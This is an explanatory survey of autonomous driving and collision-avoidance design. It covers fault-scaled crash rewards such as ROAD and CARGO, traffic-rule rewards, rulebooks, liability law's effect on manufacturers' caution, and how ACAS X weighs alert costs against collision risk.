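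## A crash penalty scaled by legal fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses blame as a constraint, but a designer can also put it into the reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROAD*, trained a simulated car whose penalty for a crash depends on its share of responsibility under Chinese traffic law. A car that is mainly at fault loses 20 points for the crash, and a car that bears only secondary responsibility loses none. (The lead author is not the Chen whose 2019 reward function Knox and colleagues audited.)

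The work later appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *GIFT Associate Professor Songan Zhang's Team Publishes Paper on Traffic Regulation Knowledge-Driven Reward Design* (2026), a uniform penalty does not distinguish a car that breaks a rule from one that another driver puts at risk. Scaling the penalty by fault is meant to avoid both the freezing that a severe penalty can cause and the recklessness that a mild one allows.

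### From traffic law to a number

The designers first needed a way to judge fault in thousands of simulated crashes. They had a language model read the regulations that implement China's Road Traffic Safety Law and extract from each rule the driving scene it applies to, the standard for assigning responsibility, and the facts needed to apply that standard. For example, one standard is that a car turning left must yield to oncoming traffic, and applying it requires each vehicle's direction and speed. They stored the results in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, with 93 scenes, 92 standards and 93 entries on the facts required.

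Next, the researchers drove a car in MetaDrive, a simulator that *MetaDrive* (2021) introduced for training driving policies on varied road layouts, and saved images of its collisions. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, identified the scene in each image. The system looked up the relevant standard and the facts it required, and the vision-language model answered questions about those facts from the image. A language model then rated the car's responsibility from 0 to 10. The final labels have only three levels: primary, shared and secondary.

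Running this process for every crash during training would have been expensive. The researchers therefore used the labels to train a smaller image classifier, with 7,696 images of crashes at intersections and 5,930 at roundabouts. During reinforcement learning, the classifier looks at each crash and sets the penalty:

crash penalty = λ × (−20) × liability ratio

The liability ratio is 1 for primary responsibility, 0.5 for shared and 0 for secondary. The scaling factor λ is 1 in the experiments. The baseline policy loses 20 points for every crash. The rest of the reward is the same for both policies. The car earns small amounts for distance, speed and staying near the centre of the road, and 40 points for arriving, and it loses 20 points if the trip ends early.

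A ratio of 0 for secondary responsibility means that a car with a smaller share of the blame receives no penalty. A car that contributed to a crash by speeding would be treated the same as a car that did nothing wrong if the classifier put both in that category.

### Fewer crashes, but not of every kind

Chen and colleagues trained each policy five times at intersections and five times at roundabouts. The table gives the average results. The last two rows are the crash rate multiplied by the shares of responsibility, so they are approximate.

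| Result | Intersection, uniform penalty | Intersection, scaled by fault | Roundabout, uniform penalty | Roundabout, scaled by fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips | 65.0% | 73.2% | 42.8% | 54.0% |
| Trips ending in a crash | 35.0% | 26.8% | 56.8% | 45.6% |
| Trips that timed out | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Crashes with primary responsibility | 57.0% | 43.5% | 56.5% | 50.8% |
| Crashes with shared responsibility | 8.8% | 4.7% | 13.9% | 11.3% |
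| Crashes with secondary responsibility | 34.2% | 51.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% |
| Trips ending in a primary-fault crash | 20.0% | 11.7% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Trips ending in a secondary-fault crash | 12.0% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% |

The total crash rate fell by 8.2 percentage points at intersections and 11.2 at roundabouts, so the car did more than trade crashes that were its own fault for crashes that were someone else's. However, the whole improvement came from crashes with primary or shared responsibility. Crashes with secondary responsibility, which carried no crash penalty, became slightly more common per trip. These increases are small, and the results table does not show how much the five runs varied, so they may be due to chance. The university's account of the journal version repeats the success rates and the changes in primary responsibility but leaves out the total crash rates.

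The baseline car almost never timed out, so it was not standing still to avoid crashes. It already earned rewards for moving and arriving, unlike a comparison method in *DriveMind* (2025) that only penalised collisions and settled at a speed near zero. ROAD's results therefore cannot show that scaling the penalty by fault gets a stationary car to move.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from judging fault. With the baseline's mix of crashes, scaling by fault would reduce the average crash penalty from 20 points to between 12 and 13, and a smaller penalty may itself have made learning easier. Training a policy with a uniform penalty of about 12 would separate the two effects, but the preprint reports no such test. The university says an analysis of λ found that raising the penalty was no substitute for scaling it by fault, but this does not show what lowering it would do.

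### Mistaken judgements of fault

The labelling process was correct for 79% of crashes at intersections and 78% at roundabouts, compared with 63% and 69% for OpenAI's GPT-4o without the knowledge graph. Retrieving the law helped, but about one label in five was still wrong, and the smaller classifier learned from these labels. Its validation set for intersections had only nine crashes with shared responsibility, and its error on that set increased late in training.

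A still image is poor evidence of who was to blame, because it does not show speed well and leaves out what happened before the impact. Even a record of the vehicles' movements may not be enough. *Ethics by Design in Autonomous Driving* found that language models judged liability inaccurately from trajectories alone, but matched police assessments when also given findings about who had breached a duty.

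Random mistakes would mainly shrink the difference between the penalties. If a fifth of labels were wrong, each swapping primary and secondary responsibility, the average penalty would be 16 points for a primary-fault crash and 4 for a secondary-fault crash. Systematic mistakes would be more dangerous, because the car could learn to have the kinds of crash for which the classifier understates the car's fault. If the same classifier also assigned responsibility in the final tests, which the preprint does not specify, those crashes would look like an improvement. The fall in total crashes is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the classifier.

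### What the formula rewards

The following example is calculated from the reward formula, not observed. Suppose a car can choose between a manoeuvre with a 10% chance of a crash that would be its fault and one with a 30% chance of a crash for which it would bear secondary responsibility. With λ = 1, the expected crash penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points for the first and 0 for the second. If the crash penalty were the only consideration, the car should choose the second manoeuvre, even though it is three times as likely to end in a crash.

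The other terms in the reward reverse that preference. The penalty for ending a trip early is also 20 points. A crash evidently ends the trip, since crashes, timeouts and successful trips add up to 100% of the results. A car that crashes would therefore incur this penalty and miss the 40 points for arriving.

| Terms included | Cost of a primary-fault crash | Cost of a secondary-fault crash | Expected cost of the 10% risk | Expected cost of the 30% risk |
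|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Crash and early-termination penalties | 40 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Both penalties and the lost arrival reward | 80 | 60 | 8 | 18 |

The preprint says the early-termination penalty applies whenever a trip ends early, but does not explicitly mention crashes. If it does not apply to them, the lost arrival reward still makes the 30% risk worse, at 12 points against 6. (These figures leave out discounting and the small rewards for driving.)

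With every term included, the penalty still favours secondary-fault crashes over primary-fault ones, but less strongly. A 10% chance of a primary-fault crash carries the same expected penalty as a 13.3% chance of a secondary-fault one, so the car should accept up to a third more crashes if it can shift most of the blame.

Two design changes could bring back the original preference. One is to let the car continue after a collision, as *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) did in its MetaDrive experiments. In a secondary-fault crash, the car would then lose only whatever progress the crash prevented. The other is to raise λ, as a designer might do because 20 points is far too small a penalty for a serious crash. This increases the loss from a primary-fault crash but leaves the loss from a secondary-fault crash at 60 points. The expected loss from the 10% risk is then 0.1 ×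 (20λ + 60), which is more than the 18 points for the 30% risk once λ is above 6. Raising λ to 100 to make the car safer would give it a strong incentive to prefer crashes that are mainly someone else's fault. Penalising the harm in every crash, with an extra penalty for fault, would avoid this.

At λ = 1, the low overall penalty is a bigger problem than how it varies with fault. Suppose the car is about to cross its last junction before arriving, and waiting ten time steps would remove all risk of a crash. The preprint does not give a discount factor, but at 1% per step, one of the settings listed in *MetaDrive*, waiting reduces the value of the arrival reward from 40 points to 36.2. Going at once therefore scores better even when the risk of a crash is far too high for a real road, up to 4.8% (3.8/80) if the car would be at fault and up to 6.4% (3.8/60) if it would bear secondary responsibility.

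Chen and colleagues also watched the trained car in situations outside the training set. It waited for oncoming traffic before turning left and gave way to vehicles already on a roundabout. At a crossroads it drove straight on with less hesitation than the baseline car. The researchers attribute this to the policy having learned that the other vehicle would be primarily responsible for a collision. That explanation fits the formula, but they support it only with selected frames and did not test what the policy had learned. As with RSS, having the right of way would not protect anyone if another driver failed to yield.

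### Rewards for obeying traffic rules

ROAD does not penalise a car for tailgating if it doesn't hit anyone. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) instead reward a car at each step for how well it obeys three formalised German motorway rules. It must keep a safe distance, stay in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign, and not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to its left.

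These rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time. Each rule has a robustness, a number that measures how fully the car satisfies or violates it. A simple measure for following distance would be the actual gap minus the required one. If the rule requires 43 m, a gap of 50 m scores +7 and a gap of 30 m scores −13. The car can therefore learn that it is getting too close long before a crash.

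An autonomous vehicle can also learn to avoid violations beyond its planning horizon. A planner that looks two seconds ahead may start to overtake a long truck and detect too late that the vehicle cannot return to the right-hand lane before a no-overtaking sign. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate future compliance from each position on the road. Its estimates began to fall about 70 m before the sign, compared with 50 m for a method that only checked the rule directly.

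Rewarding compliance at every step can discourage a car from reaching its destination. Huang and colleagues found that the expected future reward fell as the car got closer, because fewer steps remained in which to earn it. They added a separate reward for progress, so someone has to decide how to weigh progress against compliance. The network also learned the rule about traffic on the left poorly, even after they simplified it. The evaluation consists mostly of training curves and maps of the network's estimates, with no violation or crash rates, so the effect on driving is uncertain. A car can also obey all three rules and still hit someone, so even perfect compliance would not measure harm.

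### Ranking rules by priority

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules are ranked by priority. When every rule is ranked against every other, the car compares outcomes on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If the only way to avoid an obstacle is to cross a double white line, the car crosses the line, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

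A rulebook can account for the severity of a crash, which ROAD's liability ratio does not include. One of the examples measures harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This energy rises roughly with the square of speed, so a collision at 50 km/h counts as nearly three times as bad as one at 30 km/h, whoever is to blame. Rulebooks also don't rule out any outcome completely, so when every option is bad, the car takes the least bad one. A planner that rejects every unsafe path may have none left to choose.

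However, ranking rules by priority can make a car too cautious. Suppose the top rule measures the estimated probability of a collision. If waiting for an hour reduces it from one in a million to zero, the rules require the car to wait, because delay ranks lower and is not considered. Censi and colleagues allow designers to give two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. This avoids the excessive caution, but designers again face the difficulty of choosing weights.

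A rulebook can also encode fault. In another example, a car cannot stop for an object in its lane and could swerve only into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. Applied strictly, the same ranking would make a car choose a severe collision caused by someone else over a minor one that was its own fault, whereas ROAD gives fault a finite weight.

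In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) object that an incomplete ranking leaves it unclear what the car will do. Censi and colleagues leave the ranking incomplete on purpose, and expect developers to add priorities until it is complete. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that rulebooks make no explicit assumptions about how other road users behave, so they cannot guarantee that the car will behave correctly around them. Phan-Minh and colleagues propose stating those assumptions alongside the car's duties. In their example, avoiding deadlock ranks below safety but above comfort and courtesy, so a car should prefer a safe action that keeps traffic moving to one that is merely polite.

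### Risk the car could have avoided

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) defines responsibility without reference to traffic law. A car is responsible for the extra risk its action creates compared with a safer alternative. If it has priority at a junction but can predict that another driver will not stop, it is responsible for the risk it could have avoided by slowing down. ROAD would deduct nothing for the resulting crash if the other driver was mainly to blame.

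To estimate the risk of an action, CARGO predicts eight possible futures and averages the cost of the worst two. It does this for the car itself and for the other cars that its actions influence. It then compares the result with the average risk under a reference policy, which favours safer actions but stays close to the car's current behaviour:

reference probability of action a ∝ current probability of a × exp(−risk of a)

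Suppose keeping speed has a risk of 3, slowing down has a risk of 1, and the car currently keeps its speed 80% of the time. The reference policy slows down 65% of the time, so its average risk is 1.7. A car that keeps its speed is therefore responsible for 3 − 1.7 = 1.3 units of avoidable risk. During training, CARGO requires larger risk reductions from cars with more responsibility.

Teng and colleagues tested this penalty on simulated cars merging from a motorway ramp. In the heaviest traffic, 4.7% of trials included a crash, compared with 10.7% for the best other method. When they instead divided responsibility equally among the cars, which required the same caution from each, the average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s and the crash rate rose to 6.7%.

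But only 31% of the trials in heavy traffic succeeded, which was still the best result of any method. A trial counts as successful only if every car that starts on the ramp joins the motorway. In about 64% of the trials, no car crashed but at least one failed to join. The crash rate alone would therefore make the system look much more useful than it was.

CARGO also depends on learned predictions of how other drivers will respond and how risky the outcome will be. Teng and colleagues warn that errors build up over longer predictions, and that drawing more samples does not correct a biased model. Another weakness is that the formula for the reference policy makes CARGO assign less responsibility for a risky action the more habitual that action is. If the car in the example kept its speed 99% of the time instead of 80%, the reference policy would slow down only 7% of the time, and the car's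 responsibility for keeping its speed would fall from 1.3 to 0.14.

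## Liability that falls on the manufacturer

ROAD and CARGO build responsibility into a controller's training, but liability usually affects the controller less directly. A company that expects to pay for crashes asks its engineers for a more careful car, and they change the penalties, safety margins or speeds. The company has a reason to sell a reckless car if it can avoid paying for crashes, and a car that stops too readily if it pays for crashes but not for delays.

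### The rules on who pays

Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability they pay even if their precautions were reasonable. *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a discussion draft, reports that American states overwhelmingly judge drivers by negligence. When both parties were careless, most states divide the loss according to each party's share of the fault, a rule called comparative negligence.

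Product liability covers harm from defective products. It grew out of contract law, under which a buyer could usually claim only from the seller. In 1916 a New York court let a man recover damages from Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect most claims over automated cars to allege a design defect. In most states, such a claim depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Lawyers describe product liability as strict, but this test uses much of the same reasoning as negligence.

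Courts often decide what is reasonable by the Hand rule, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the right-hand side is the reduction in expected loss.

In *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (2025), Kraus, Boggess and colleagues propose that computers use this rule to judge whether an automated car acted acceptably. In their example, a ball rolls into the road, a child runs after it, and the car does not stop. They compare a speeding car on a quiet street with one under the limit on a busy highway. The dollar values of injuries come from the US National Safety Council, and the other figures are invented.

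| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Expected loss from not stopping | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Does the rule require a stop? | Yes | No |

The burden is much greater on the highway because the vehicle behind would hit the stopping car. It slightly exceeds the $1,869,000 that Kraus and colleagues assign to a death, so they treat a fatal collision as virtually certain. If the chance of a fatal collision were below about 46%, the expected burden would be less than $868,190 and the rule would require the car to stop.

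Despite this weakness, the calculation counts the harm of stopping, which an objective that scores standing still as zero omits. Kraus and colleagues offer the method only as a proposal. It needs experts to agree on how a reasonable automated car would behave in each kind of situation, and nobody has yet assembled the data to test it.

### A maker that pays only for crashes

Liability can lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong level of caution. Suppose a company can sell its car with one of three settings, which cause the following amounts of harm.

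| Setting | Crash harm | Delay harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (moderate) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B (very cautious) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| C (aggressive) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Society loses least under A, but a manufacturer that pays for all the crash harm and none of the delay pays 4 under A and 3 under B, so it chooses B.

In practice the maker bears some of the delay, because passengers pay less for a slow ride. It may also escape some of the crash harm, for example when victims do not sue. If it bears a fraction s of the crash harm and a fraction q of the delay harm, a setting costs it

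s × crash harm + q × delay harm

Setting A costs the manufacturer least when its share of the crash harm, s, is more than a fifth of its share of the delay harm, q, and less than four times q. A manufacturer that bears half the delay harm therefore chooses A if it pays for more than 10% of the crash harm. If it pays for only 5%, C costs it 0.45 and A costs it 0.70, so weak liability leads it to choose C, the aggressive setting. If it bears all the crash harm but only a tenth of the delay harm, B costs it 3.5 and A costs it 4.1, so it chooses B, the cautious setting. Liability is therefore most likely to cause excessive caution when the car delays people who are not the manufacturer's customers, such as drivers stuck behind it.

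The maker chooses B only if it must pay for every crash, as it would under strict liability. Under the Hand rule, a maker that chose A was not negligent and pays nothing, because moving to B would add 4 in delay to prevent 1 in crash harm. A maker that chose C was negligent and pays 9, because moving to A would add 1 in delay to prevent 5 in crash harm. The maker pays no damages under either A or B, so even a small loss of fares from delay is enough to make it prefer A. This result holds only if the court counts delay to everyone on the road as part of the burden.

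### What juries may do instead

Marchant and Bazzi give several reasons to doubt that American juries would weigh costs and benefits this way. A jury considers one crash, after it has happened, with an injured person in the courtroom. The victim's expert can nearly always suggest a software change that would have prevented the crash. Adding a few lines of code seems to cost almost nothing, although the engineers had countless other situations to prepare for before the crash.

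A good overall safety record may not protect the manufacturer either. General Motors argued that placing the fuel tanks on the sides of its pickup trucks made the trucks safer overall, even if slightly less safe in side impacts. Juries largely ignored this argument and considered only side impacts. Marchant and Bazzi also expect courts to compare an automated car with other automated cars rather than with human drivers, so a car that drives better than any person could still be judged defective.

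Juries can even punish a company for making the comparison that the Hand rule calls for. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors, though a judge later cut the award sharply. Nearly all of it was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The company had rejected a safer fuel-tank design that would have cost $8.59 per vehicle, and the jury saw a 1973 memo that weighed such costs against lives. In experiments that Marchant and Bazzi describe, mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages against companies that had carried out a cost-benefit analysis, and the awards were larger when the analysis put a higher value on life. Knox and colleagues advise putting a monetary value on everything that matters in a drive, but this could increase a manufacturer's risk of punitive damages, since a lawyer could show the resulting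 reward function to a jury.

Manufacturers may also pay when someone else was to blame. In 2017 a motorcyclist collided with a self-driving car that General Motors was testing in San Francisco. The police attributed the crash solely to him, but he sued and the company settled. The terms are secret, so the case shows only that a police finding against the rider does not prevent him from bringing a claim against the manufacturer.

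Jurors may be lenient towards manufacturers if automated cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and a manufacturer that complies with a credible safety standard is less likely to face punitive damages. Marchant and Bazzi mention Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a possible basis for such a standard. If such a standard were adopted, manufacturers would have a reason to keep its following distances even where they are longer than traffic conditions justify.

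Their main concern is that liability will raise prices and delay the introduction of safer cars. One could plausibly infer from their account that liability also makes the cars drive too cautiously, though they do not argue this, because a crash victim can sue over a missing line of code but a commuter cannot sue over a five-minute delay. However, a needless stop can also cause a crash, and the manufacturer may have to pay for it.

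### How drivers respond to careful cars

Liability also affects the other people on the road. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models this effect as a game in which the players choose in turn.

1. A lawmaker sets one standard of care for automated cars and another for human drivers, aiming for the lowest total cost of crashes and care.
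2. A single manufacturer chooses its sensors, which determine how much care its cars take. It wants the lowest total of sensor costs and crash payments.
3. Human drivers, who can recognise automated cars, choose how carefully to drive near them. Care costs them effort, but it reduces their expected crash losses.

In the basic version, the probability that a meeting between an automated car and a human driver ends in a crash is

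1/(20c + 20h + 1)

where c is the car's level of care and h is the driver's. Every crash costs 6 units. The manufacturer's share of that cost is

(σ/c)/(σ/c + τ/h)

where σ and τ are the legal standards for the car and the driver. This is a form of comparative negligence, since a party pays more the further its care falls short of its standard relative to the other party's. If the standards are equal, c = 1 and h = 0.5, the pair crash in about 3% of their meetings and the manufacturer pays a third of the loss. When two of its own cars collide, it pays for everything.

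With equal standards, the manufacturer buys poor sensors while automated cars are rare, because few crashes involve them. Automated cars drive less carefully than the human drivers they meet until they make up about 15% of traffic. As their share grows from 10% to 80%, the manufacturer buys better sensors, and drivers take less care near its cars because those sensors protect them. Economists call this moral hazard. It offsets part of the safety gain, but the total crash rate still falls as automated cars become more common.

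Di and colleagues also varied the weight that the manufacturer gives to the cost of sensors. Multiplying this weight by ten affects the manufacturer's choice in the same way as dividing its crash payments by ten, so the result shows what very weak liability would do. The cars take much less care than human drivers, who have to compensate by driving more carefully. Crashes become more frequent as automated cars grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. When automated cars have replaced human drivers entirely, both the crash rate and the total cost are higher than if everyone still drove themselves.

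Halving the weight has the same effect as doubling the crash payments. The automated cars become more careful, drivers near them become less careful, and crashes fall overall. The total cost is slightly higher than in the basic version only when automated cars exceed 90% of traffic, because the extra care then costs more than it saves.

The lawmaker can shift care between automated cars and human drivers by setting different standards for each. When the standard for automated cars is five times the standard for people, the cars take a lot of care and people take little. Reversing the ratio makes people more careful. The best ratio of the human standard to the automated one starts above 1 and falls below it once automated cars exceed half of traffic. By the paper's definitions, this means the law should be stricter with people at first and with automated cars later. But the paper's discussion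 of the same result gives the opposite order, so the paper is a poor guide to which group the law should treat more strictly.

These findings illustrate possible incentives and do not predict crash rates, because Di and colleagues chose the formulas and values to give the game a single solution and did not fit them to traffic data. The model also cannot produce a paralysed car, because an automated car takes more care by having better sensors, which do not slow it down. The total cost has no separate term for delay to other traffic. Excessive care in this model mostly means spending too much on equipment.

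### Evidence from doctors

There appears to be no direct evidence that liability makes automated cars too cautious. Di and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability leads most manufacturers to program their cars very conservatively, but they support this with videos that Californians posted of Waymo's driverless cars. Even if those cars were too cautious, the cause might have been weak prediction, concern for the company's reputation or fear of losing a permit. A better test would compare the same software before and after a change in liability law, on the same streets and with the same regulator.

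Medicine provides better measurements of a related effect, defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra care to protect themselves from lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied the American military health system. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families could, and so could anyone the system sent to a civilian hospital. Some military hospitals closed, which moved patients to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health and helped the researchers separate the effect of liability from other differences between patients. They found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

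The comparison supports the idea that liability can lead professionals to take precautions that aren't worth the burden they impose, especially when others bear it. An insurer usually pays for an unnecessary scan, much as other drivers are delayed by an unnecessary stop. But the 5% figure does not apply to cars, because defensive medicine usually means doing more for a patient, while defensive settings make a car do less. A manufacturer's choice of settings also affects every car in its fleet, whereas a doctor decides one case at a time.

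### Penalties that do not need a crash

Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interests, helps to explain what regulators can add to liability. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser use it to distinguish two ways of controlling an automated car. Behaviour-based control requires the car to follow set rules, and suits tasks whose correct action engineers can specify in advance, such as stopping at a red light. Outcome-based control assesses the car by its results, and suits tasks such as merging, where the right action is hard to specify but success is easier to measure. Crash liability is a form of outcome-based control over manufacturers, but it covers only one of the outcomes that matter.

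California's April 2026 rules add penalties that can apply even if no victim sues. Police can cite the company that operates a driverless car for a traffic violation, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a company's fleet.

Citations can make some harmful stops expensive, because blocking a junction is itself a violation. In the example above, a manufacturer that pays for all crash harm prefers A to B once it also bears more than a quarter of the delay harm, and citations could help bring it to that point. They don't deter delay that breaks no rule, such as hesitating too long at a clear junction, and they may even add to it. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, a manufacturer that fears a citation has a reason to make its car wait.

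Fleet restrictions can be much more expensive, since the maker also loses fares from cars that caused no harm. Their effect on caution depends on when the department imposes them. Suppose it does so only after crashes, and this doubles the maker's cost from crash harm. The maker then prefers A only if it bears more than half of the delay harm, rather than more than a quarter. If the department also restricts fleets whose stalled cars block traffic, the very cautious setting becomes more expensive too.

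## The cost of a false alarm in ACAS X and in Uber's 2018 test car

A manufacturer that pays for crashes but not for delays has little reason to count the harm of a needless stop. Engineers who design collision warnings for aircraft have to count the harm of false alarms, because pilots may stop obeying a system that keeps giving them needless warnings. The developers of ACAS X, a newer system of this kind, therefore assigned each warning a penalty and had a computer weigh it against the risk of collision. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms in their self-driving test cars, so they blocked emergency braking for one second. In March 2018, one of those cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

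### Warnings during normal flight

Regulators require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), currently TCAS II. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio, extends their paths in straight lines, and applies a large set of hand-written rules to decide whether the pilots should climb or descend. TCAS has greatly reduced the risk of mid-air collision, but most of its alerts go to crews who are flying normally and safely. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) attributes 51% of the alerts recorded in the United States to one routine procedure, in which aircraft pass 500 ft (about 150 m) above or below each other in visual conditions.

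Straight-line projection can also miss a real danger, because it ignores unlikely manoeuvres that lead to a collision. A designer could instead plan for every manoeuvre the other aircraft might make. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) warn in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* that this sets off too many alerts, much as planning for every possible movement in a crowd leaves a robot with no acceptable path. A needless climb disrupts traffic and may bring the aircraft close to a third one. ACAS X considers many possible paths but weights each by its probability.

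### From costs to a lookup table

The 2011 prototype describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they pass, and the advice the pilots have already received. Each second, it can stay silent or advise a climb or descent of 1,500 ft per minute. It can later strengthen that advice to 2,500 ft per minute or reverse its direction. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assigned these costs:

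| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening the advice | 0.009 |
| Reversing the advice | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. At these costs, an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than about one percentage point. The drive-or-park inequality involves the same kind of trade. The developers say they chose the costs somewhat arbitrarily.

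A computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. The lowest expected cost with k seconds to go is

J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, C is its immediate cost, and T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ a second later. The costs for the last second are known, so the computer can work backwards to calculate the costs for each earlier second. This method, called dynamic programming, covers every possible sequence of events without listing them all.

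The prototype divides encounters into 8.7 million situations, and its table takes up 263 MB. Every second, the system on board looks up the cost of each action in the table and picks the one with the lowest. In one simulated encounter, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, waiting 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system advised a descent.

### How a higher alert cost delays warnings

Waiting can avoid an unnecessary alert, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own, but it leaves the pilots less time to respond if the aircraft do not. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the alert cost determines whether the system alerts now or waits.

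Two aircraft are 30 seconds from passing each other. If the system alerts now, the probability of a near collision is 0.1%. If it waits five seconds, there is a 50% chance that the danger will have passed. Otherwise it alerts then, and the probability of a near collision is 1%. With an alert cost of c, the expected costs are

alert now: c + 0.001

wait: 0.5 × (c + 0.01) = 0.5c + 0.005

Alerting now has the lower expected cost only if c is below 0.008. The prototype sets c at 0.01, so the system waits. Waiting halves the number of alerts but raises the average probability of a near collision from 0.1% to 0.5%. If c exceeded 0.19, the system would never alert, assuming that aircraft still converging after five seconds have a 20% chance of a near collision without an alert.

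The prototype delays some alerts for this reason. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it waits until it is clearer which will pass above the other, since an early choice might need reversing. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which has no such delay.

A modelling error also kept the prototype from alerting. Its developers had assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, though some respond faster. In the model, a first alert in the last five seconds could not prevent a collision, so even a small alert cost was enough to rule it out, and the prototype never issued one that late. Lowering the alert cost would not have fixed this, but allowing for a range of response times did.

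Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos measured the tradeoff between alerts and safety in a million simulated encounters, using a model of air traffic based on nine months of radar data. The figures below are for a version of the prototype that plans for the worst of three assumptions about how much aircraft change their vertical speed.

| System | Alert cost | Alerts per 1,000 encounters | Near collisions per 1,000 encounters |
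|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none | 929 | 11.3 |
| Prototype | 0.01 | 963 | 0.3 |
| Prototype | 0.1 | 831 | 2.9 |

Raising the cost of an alert tenfold avoided about 50 alerts for every extra near collision. This is within the expected range, because one near collision counts as much as 100 alerts at a cost of 0.01 and as much as 10 at a cost of 0.1. Nearly all these encounters were close enough to trigger an alert, so the rates do not apply to ordinary flights.

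### Tuning against separate measures

Minimising the expected cost helps only if the costs reflect the right priorities. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the developers judged each version by other measures and then changed the costs. They produced nine versions in fifteen months.

The developers of ACAS X measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They measured disruption to air traffic by counting alerts during normal procedures. To measure pilots' acceptance, they counted how often the system reversed its advice or advised pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude, both of which can confuse a crew. They estimated safety from millions of simulated encounters. For the other measures, they relied mainly on replays of more than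 100,000 real encounters and examined hundreds individually.

The first version of ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which turned that penalty into a constraint.

The number of alerts was also an incomplete measure of disruption. The first three versions of ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of them told pilots to climb or descend, which is more disruptive than telling them to level off. The developers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one. Later versions replaced many of the instructions to climb or descend with milder advice.

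| Measure | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer (the paper gives both figures) |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer (the paper gives both figures) |
| Advice to cross altitudes | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advice | 6% more |

ACAS X starts with the mildest advice expected to be safe, so it had to strengthen that advice more often. The risk ratio fell from 3.60% to 1.48%. The system's intervention caused just over half of the remaining near collisions.

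The reduction in alerts probably overstates ACAS X's advantage, because the replayed encounters were ones in which TCAS had alerted and so omit any in which only ACAS X would alert. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that, in tests of specific procedures, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, a procedure that the developers had not modelled. They then developed a separate table for it.

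### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for them. The learner controls the simulated environment around the system under test and receives more reward when the events leading to a failure are more probable.

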